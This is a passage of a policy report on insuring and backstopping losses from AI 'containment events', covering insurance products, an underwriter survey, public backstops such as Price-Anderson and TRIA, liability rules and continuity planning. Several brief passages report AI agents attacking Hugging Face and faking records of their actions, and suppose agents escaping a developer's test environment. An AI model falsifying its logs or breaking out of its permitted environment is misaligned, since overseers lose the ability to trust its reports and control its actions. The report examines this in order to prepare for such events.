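| HSB, part of Munich Re | Lawsuits against small businesses over their use of AI | Launched in March 2026 |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data and some legal claims, as an addition to cyber cover | Introduced in October 2024 |
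| Chaucer and Armilla (Vanguard AI) | Events with both cyber and AI causes, with an agreed split between policies | Combines Chaucer's cyber cover with Armilla's AI policy |

These products fill gaps. Armilla's policy, for example, can pay when an AI system fails without a cyberattack. But Leung and colleagues relied mainly on marketing material, which may describe broader coverage than the contracts provide. They also found no public product that covers the accumulated losses when one model fails across many businesses.

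Specialist policies have low limits compared with the losses such a failure could cause, and insurers have good reason to keep them low. If just 300 policies of $50 million each paid in full, claims would total $15 billion, about the size of the cyber insurance market in 2025. Some insurers avoid covering the largest models. Futurism reports that Mosaic covers some software with embedded AI but not large language models, which its head of European cyber insurance called "too much of a black box".

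Businesses want more cover than this. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted insurance for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand was highest among companies that used AI heavily or had already had serious incidents. This could cause "adverse selection", in which the riskiest customers buy the most insurance and push up the price for everyone else.

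### The Lloyd's Market Association survey

In April 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association sent its members a survey of 31 questions about possible AI losses. The survey covered 65 scenarios in 10 classes of insurance, and members could answer on those they knew about. Of the 144 responses, 94% came from underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price.

The association published results only for the four scenarios with the most responses. It gave each scenario a "viability" score for how plausible it was and a "magnitude" score for how much of a policy's limit it might use up. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and multiplying them gives an overall impact score out of 25.

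| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: an AI malfunction causes downtime and lost business | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Professional indemnity: AI gives a client wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| Accident and health: a self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Product recall: a product designed or made by AI causes harm | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

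In one place, the report also gives the professional indemnity scenario a viability of 2.73, which would reduce its overall impact to 10.37 but still leave it ranked first.

The viability score reflects how common underwriters thought the described use of AI was among customers. Product recall scored low because underwriters believed few manufacturers let AI design or make products, not because such products would be safe. Half of those who answered thought such a recall could use up the whole policy limit.

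Underwriters were fairly relaxed, with only 18% of responses across all scenarios rating customers' safety procedures as inadequate. The evidence is thin, however. Some of the four scenarios received as few as six responses. The published percentages for the cyber scenario are nearly all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that only eight or 16 people answered. The association acknowledges that the responses were opinions and were not based on claims data. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI.

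The survey also left out the features that would make a containment event hard to insure. Respondents had to assume that their policies covered each loss, so their answers don't show how exclusions would affect claims. The Lloyd's Market Association's full list shows that it removed two accumulation scenarios, one for liability and one for property insurance, and one about a power-grid failure caused by AI. No scenario involved an authority ordering a model offline. Underwriters answered a year before agents attacked Hugging Face. Their answers are useful on individual losses in 2025, but not as evidence that the industry could withstand thousands of losses at once.

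### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes reports that the company also said one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (*Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

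Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's experience with smaller claims is better evidence that its insurance is limited. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, although copyright is a much more familiar risk than loss of control. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities in the prospectus, which are promises to compensate others with no maximum.

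Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover them.

### What an insurer can do now

Insurers can prepare for a containment event without knowing its probability. They first need to find out which customers depend on the same models. An insurer can ask each customer which models it uses, for what work, and how quickly it could switch to another provider. The insurer also needs to know about indirect use, since a company may buy payroll or security software without realising which model runs inside it.

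This map shows how much the insurer could owe after one failure. Suppose 4,000 of its 10,000 customers depend on the same model, and each has a $1 million limit. The insurer could owe up to $4 billion. If it can afford to lose only $500 million, it could cap payments for failures of a shared model at $125,000 per customer. Customers would have less protection, but they would know in advance how much they could claim.

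Zhu recommends separate limits for AI losses, so that one AI event can't use up cover meant for ordinary cyberattacks. Prices should also depend on what an agent has permission to do, because an agent that can send payments or change live software is a greater risk than one that drafts text for a person to check.

Insurers can pass part of the risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Under a quota share, a reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and the losses. Under aggregate cover, it pays once an insurer's total losses for the year exceed an agreed amount. Either arrangement protects the insurer, but a reinsurer that covers many insurers may accumulate their exposure to the same model, so it also needs to map that exposure.

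Scenarios can test whether these limits would hold. A useful exercise would include a breach, the emergency stop that follows, and a slow recovery, because the same customer might claim for all three. It should also include the insurer's own weaknesses, since its investments might fall along with AI shares and its staff might process claims slowly if they relied on the model that had gone offline.

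Finally, the insurer can define the event in the contract before anyone has a claim. The wording should settle at least these questions:

- Which models, versions and providers does the cover include?
- Does it apply to a government order, a voluntary shutdown, or both?
- When does the outage begin, and does it end when customers can use an older model?
- Does a breach followed by an emergency stop count as one event or two?
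- What records must the customer keep to prove the cause?

Whether losses count as one event or several can change an insurance payout by billions of dollars. After the World Trade Center was destroyed in 2001, insurers and the leaseholder spent years in court over whether the two aircraft had caused one event or two.

Zhu wants policies to require logs, approval records and model histories. But some of the agents in the July attack faked records of their actions, so an insurer should insist on logs that agents cannot alter.

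A simpler design would pay a fixed sum whenever a named model was unavailable for, say, 24 hours. Customers would get money quickly without having to prove their losses, but the payment might be far more or less than they had lost. Leung and colleagues note that the market has no accepted trigger of this kind for AI. An outage is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the damage from a breach in which the model kept running.

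### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC but finished his research before joining it, argues that they could do the same for AI companies. An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has reason to inspect them, demand precautions and charge careful customers less. Fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick, and car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags.

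His best example is nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report put the figure at once in 20,000 years. The insurers were much closer to the actual rate, although they had very little data. They also inspected plants and rated their safety.

Trout thinks AI companies need this outside pressure because competition rewards speed, and because a company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, a $200 billion claim would be about six times its yearly revenue.

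But bankruptcy weakens an insurer's incentives too. If the insurer with 10,000 policies and a 1% yearly chance of owing $10 billion has only $2 billion, its owners can lose no more than that. The danger costs them an average of $20 million a year, although the insured losses average $100 million. A safety programme that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be worth the money for everyone together, but not for the insurer's owners.

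Many victims would have no insurance. If the event did $200 billion of damage in total, the average cost to society would be $2 billion a year, 100 times the cost to the insurer's owners.

Rare disasters are also easy to ignore. An insurer that leaves a 1% yearly risk out of its prices has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the disaster. During that time it looks more efficient than a cautious competitor and can take customers from it. Regulators try to prevent this by setting capital requirements. For example, European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 200. These requirements work only if supervisors recognise the risk, and they don't cover disasters rarer than that.

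Trout's critics, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety in a way that makes companies safer. Trout accepts that insurance can encourage carelessness, and that insurers sometimes gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. After an AI breach, that secrecy could stop other companies from learning about the same flaw. Incident-reporting laws such as California's reduce this danger.

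The record of cyber insurance is mixed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never became able to verify customers' security well enough to keep risk in check. Trout is more positive about recent progress, noting that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second login check.

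Insurers are more promising as regulators of common, medium-sized failures than of catastrophes. They could refuse cover to a developer that runs dangerous tests without monitoring, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. They could also offer discounts to hospitals and banks that keep a second AI provider, which would reduce the harm from an emergency stop. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies altogether has no financial reason to do either.

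Trout proposes insuring catastrophes through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Each member would pay for the others' accidents, so all would have a reason to demand good safety practices. American nuclear operators already insure some of their risks this way.

A mutual could help AI companies share safety research and inspect one another. But it would have only a few large members, which might use the same methods and suffer the same failures. As competitors, they would also have reasons to hide information from each other's inspectors. Trout concedes that pooling is not very effective for rare, severe risks and expects most of the benefit to come from monitoring. The mutual might therefore make a catastrophe less likely, but it would still need a backstop (a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear) to cover one.

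## Public backstops and planning by other institutions

Private insurers could pay for only a small part of the losses from a severe containment event. The victims, the owners of the AI company responsible, or taxpayers would bear the rest. No US programme promises to pay for an accidental AI disaster, so Congress would probably have to decide afterwards who pays. For nuclear accidents and terrorism, it has decided this in advance.

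### The Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who pays if an accident harms the public:

1. Operator's insurance: each nuclear site carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most that the market offers.
2. Industry pool: if the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this pool until an accident happens.
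3. Surcharge: the owners may have to pay another 5%, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion.
4. Liability cap: the industry owes nothing above that total. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the law names no source for the money.

After a $10 billion nuclear accident, the operator's insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay $100 million per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims might wait more than four years for the full amount.

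In return for the cap, operators accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. This can get money to victims quickly. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left their homes during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

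No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion.

The nuclear industry's pool would be hard to copy for AI because so few companies develop frontier AI. Six companies would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors can provide.

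### The terrorism risk programme

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and many then stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 makes insurers offer this cover on many kinds of commercial policy, while the government shares the largest losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the steps:

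1. Certification: the Treasury Secretary certifies that the event was an act of terrorism.
2. Trigger: insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in the year.
3. Insurer's share: each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the types of insurance that the programme covers.
4. Federal share: the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
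5. Cap: neither the government nor insurers that have paid their share owe anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.
6. Recoupment: if the industry's own payments are below a set level, $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must recover 140% of its spending on the shortfall. It does this through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those without terrorism cover.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in relevant premiums last year and loses $700 million in a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million and, if full recoupment applies, later collects $560 million from policyholders.

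The programme was due to expire at the end of 2027. On 8 December 2026, the House passed an extension to 2034 that the Senate had already approved, and sent it to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). The two chambers had earlier disagreed about key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so some of the figures above may change.

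Most containment events would not qualify, because the law requires that an individual or group acted to coerce the American public or government. An attack by terrorists using AI could meet that test, but an AI system's accidental escape or an emergency stop would not. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, which many businesses would need if a faulty model gave their clients bad advice.

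Even in cyberattacks, the role of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) programme is uncertain. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann asks whether a programme designed for physical attacks could realistically cope with catastrophic cyberterrorism. In June 2022, GAO, the US government's audit office, recommended that two federal departments assess cyber coverage, and later told Congress that the recommendations were still open.

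### Allen's four proposals

In September 2026, Gregory Allen set out four proposals in a paper for CSIS. They are meant to make AI easier to insure, with a federal backstop held in reserve:

1. An incident database. Companies would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily and anonymously, in return for some protection from enforcement. American pilots already report near misses on similar terms. A separate law would make companies report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
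2. A working group of state and federal officials. It would advise on how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. A layered backstop based on Price-Anderson. The government would pay only after private insurance and an industry pool.
4. Licensed verifiers. Independent organisations would check AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers could see what they were covering.

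Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop but not put it into effect until the database has enough information to set its terms. The law would define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. This should avoid years of litigation like the dispute over NotPetya.

Allen bases the size of the layers on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include staff from insurers and AI companies. The report suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These lower layers would make developers share the cost, but with a $20 billion pool, a $200 billion catastrophe would still leave the government with $179.5 billion to pay, about 90% of the total.

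Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect a private market to develop without this help, as it did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that a backstop would then never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the promise itself could make companies less careful, which this reply leaves out. The database and the working group are easier to defend because they would be useful whether or not a private market develops.

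The verifiers are more controversial. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that states would license the verifiers and could ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but verifiers would still depend on developers for income. Allen also has a stake in the verifier model, because his sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, developed it.

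### Making insurers cost an AI disaster

The terrorism programme also produces information. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying one part of it for AI. They point out that the Treasury makes insurers estimate the cost of an imaginary attack every year, although almost none of these attacks resembles anything in the insurers' claims records.

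In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. Insurers receive the location and assumptions about damage and casualties. They then work out what they would owe under their existing policies and who would pay:

| Payment | Amount |
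|---|---|
| Insurers, before federal help begins | $5.0 billion |
| Their reinsurers, before federal help begins | $3.5 billion |
| Federal government | $4.8 billion |
| Insurers' share of the remaining losses | $0.6 billion |
| Reinsurers' share of the remaining losses | $0.6 billion |
| Total, before rounding | $14.6 billion |

Nearly nine-tenths of the total came from the cyberattack rather than the crash. In the previous year's exercise, a physical attack on Newark, New Jersey, cost insurers only about $1.5 billion.

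Carpenter and colleagues leave the details of an AI version open. In one possible scenario, agents escape from a developer's test environment and damage 2,000 companies, and the model is then ordered offline for ten days. Insurers would report what they would owe for the breach and for the shutdown, which policies exclude either, and how their answers would change if the shutdown lasted a month.

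The answers could show where accumulation is worst and which insurers might fail, and they would help Congress set the size of a backstop. The exercise would be cheap, since Carpenter and colleagues put spending on the entire terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year. Trout also favours such exercises because they make insurers think about dangers they would otherwise leave out of their prices.

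The exercise's main limitation is that it would not show how likely a disaster is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to make insurers give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. But insurers in the terrorism exercise must assume that the attack happens, so their answers can't show whether it is plausible.

Insured losses can also understate the damage. If every insurer excluded AI, the reported total could fall to zero while the damage stayed the same. An AI exercise should therefore count losses that policies exclude. It would also need to include lawsuits, which the Treasury has left out every year except 2020 because they are hard to predict.

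Computer models can estimate the probability of losses of different sizes, though not very reliably. The Federal Insurance Office modelled a self-spreading ransomware attack on a widely used operating system, which resembles the failure of a widely used AI model. It estimated losses of at least $3.3 billion in the worst year in 100 and at least $49.2 billion in the worst year in 1,000. The second figure is almost 12 times what the insurers in the model earned from cyber insurance in a year. The model did not account for reinsurance or exclusions, so insurers might pay less.

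### Would a backstop encourage recklessness?

"Moral hazard" means that people take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap an unjustified subsidy for this reason, and Allen cites a similar warning about the terrorism programme. Moral hazard should be a bigger problem for AI than for terrorism, because a developer can do far more to make its models safer than an office owner can do to prevent terrorism.

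Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, and could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk.

| Who bears the loss | Most they could lose | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| The developer, without a cap | $50 billion | $250 million |
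| The developer, with a $16 billion cap | $16 billion | $80 million |

Without a cap, the precaution is worth buying, but a cap lets the developer save money by leaving it out. A cap above $50 billion would make no difference, because bankruptcy already limits what the developer can lose.

A risk-based fee could correct this. If the government promised to pay the $184 billion above the cap, it could charge the developer 1% of that sum, or $1.84 billion a year. The precaution would halve the fee, saving the developer $920 million. Adding the $80 million in the table brings the developer's benefit to $1 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society.

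However, the fee depends on an estimate of the risk. If officials put the risk at only 0.1%, the precaution would save $92 million in fees and $172 million overall, so the developer would not buy it. Neither existing programme charges this kind of fee. Price-Anderson bills every reactor equally after an accident, and the terrorism surcharge falls on businesses that had nothing to do with the loss.

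Another answer is to offer the backstop only to developers that admit outside evaluators and protect their model weights. But if a developer broke these rules, the government could hardly refuse to help the victims, so it would have to pay them and punish the company separately. The Department of Energy has a similar arrangement with the contractors that run its nuclear sites. It covers their liability in full but can fine them for safety violations, and their directors and employees can face criminal charges.

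The third answer is a backstop without a cap. The government would pay victims, or the insurers of affected businesses, and then recover as much as it could from the developer. This protects the public without limiting what a careless company can lose. The nuclear industry insisted on a cap before it would build reactors, but AI companies have raised enormous sums without one, so they have a much weaker case for one. Even with no cap, the developer in the example would ignore three-quarters of the damage it might cause, which is a good reason to combine the backstop with safety conditions.

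### Who should be liable

Liability law determines how much of the damage a developer has to pay for. Under fault-based liability, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult with AI because the industry has few settled standards of care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

Strict liability gives a developer reason to take precautions that a court would not think to ask about, and to consider whether a risky project is worth doing. Trout favours it for certain catastrophes because insurers could then focus on preventing harm instead of arguing about blame. He cites the laws of the 1910s that made American employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

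The objection to strict liability is that a developer may have little control over what its customers do. A company that sells a general-purpose model might have to pay for a crime that a user worked hard to hide. Limiting strict liability to harms from a system's own unintended actions would avoid most such cases.

Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Weil proposes charging developers for some of that risk in advance through punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. If a small accident shows that a developer risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for that risk as well.

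Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million accident and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. If the developer could pay only $50 billion, no court could collect the other $150 billion. That uncollectable loss averages $150 million a year. A court would have to add $1.5 billion to the award for each $10 million accident, which happens about once in ten years, to charge the developer for it.

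Such an award would be 150 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Lawmakers would therefore have to change the rules, and even a new law might not survive a constitutional challenge. The proposal would also give companies a strong reason to hide small accidents, which Allen's database relies on them to report.

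*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses and wider punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Compulsory insurance guarantees victims at least some money. Weil prefers it to verifiers that developers choose, because an insurer that is too lenient risks its own money. But a developer that could not find an insurer would have to stop work, which would give a few insurance companies the power to decide who may build AI. Trout suggests that if private cover remained unavailable, the government could make insurers offer it through a shared pool.

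Amodei takes a more moderate position. In his second pacing essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he says that regulation should not weaken existing liability law and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. An Ohio bill, by contrast, would give verified systems a presumption against liability that only evidence of serious misconduct could overcome. But Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, which would cost Anthropic less than strict liability. He and Mowshowitz both think that liability alone can't ensure safety.

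Liability law would do little for businesses that merely lost access to a model. American courts rarely award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so these customers would depend on their contracts. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to 12 months of the customer's fees. A hospital that paid $500,000 a year could recover at most $500,000, even if an outage cost it $5 million.

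### How a halt could spread through credit markets

Central banks worry instead that a halt to AI could damage the lenders that finance it. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

The effect of a halt would depend on how long investors expected it to last. A hypothetical data-centre company with yearly revenue of $1.5 billion, running costs of $400 million and debt payments of $900 million would have $200 million left each year. A ten-day stop would cost it about $41 million, which it could absorb. If a long halt cut its revenue by a third, it would be $300 million short each year and might default.

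The damage could then spread in several ways:

- Pension funds, banks and insurers that hold the company's bonds would lose money.
- Some companies in the AI industry invest in their own customers. If a developer cut its orders, a chipmaker could lose both sales and the value of its investment.
- Lenders that could not tell who had suffered losses might stop lending even to healthy companies.
- AI share prices could fall sharply, which would make it harder for companies to raise money.

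A permanent ceiling could have a larger effect than a short emergency stop, because investors would expect years of lower chip demand. Regulators could reduce the shock by announcing the ceiling early and introducing it in steps.

Financial supervisors can prepare by finding out who holds AI debt, including debt that reaches banks and insurers through investment funds. They can test whether those banks and insurers would survive a halt. A realistic test would combine a fall in the value of AI investments with the loss of the AI tools that banks use, since both could happen on the same day. In a crisis, a central bank could lend to sound banks against good collateral. It should avoid promising to rescue AI companies, because that would create the same moral hazard as a free backstop.

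This preparation, like stocks of food and medicine, would make it easier for leaders to order an emergency stop. The officials who would order the stop need a direct line to the central bank so that emergency lending is ready when the stop becomes public.

Some cooperation has begun. Carpenter and colleagues note that in April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the then chair of the Federal Reserve called leading banks together to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos. The meeting was about what a powerful model might do to banks, not how they would cope if a halt left them without one.

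### What a hospital or bank can do

Some financial firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. Since January 2025, European Union rules have required them to keep a register of these suppliers and an exit plan for those that support critical work. A hospital or bank anywhere could take similar steps for AI:

1. List every service that depends on AI, and the model behind it.
2. Decide how long each service can stop before someone suffers serious harm. Medication checks may have minutes, while marketing can wait for weeks.
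3. Arrange a second supplier with a different model for the most urgent services. The contract should reserve capacity, since thousands of other customers will want it at the same time.
4. Keep a method that needs no frontier model, such as paper forms, simple software or a small model on the organisation's own computers.
5. Practise. Staff could work one shift every three months without AI, which would also show which skills they were losing.
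6. Keep a record of what AI agents are doing, outside the agents' control, so that staff can find and finish tasks that stop halfway.
7. Check the system before reconnecting it, and start with work that a person reviews.

A second supplier helps less if the same event can shut down both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of a long outage in a year. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. But if a quarter of outages come from government orders that cover every frontier model, the chance of losing both at once is at least 0.5%, more than 12 times as high. The fourth step is therefore essential for any service that protects lives or keeps payments moving.

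These fallbacks will be slower or less accurate than AI, so managers should decide in advance what to give up:

| Service | Fallback without frontier AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: patient notes | Short standard forms | Less detail, and more of doctors' time |
| Hospital: reading scans | Radiologists take the most urgent cases first | Longer waits for other patients |
| Bank: fraud checks | Fixed rules and lower payment limits | More delays to genuine payments |
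| Bank: customer service | Staff handle lost cards and blocked accounts first | Long waits for routine questions |
| Bank: software changes | Security repairs only | New features arrive late |

Large organisations can afford most backup measures, but a rural hospital may not be able to pay for a second supplier or spare staff. Governments could fund shared arrangements for small hospitals, such as a regional team that steps in during an outage. That would probably cost much less than compensating the hospitals afterwards, and it would protect patients from harm that compensation can't undo.
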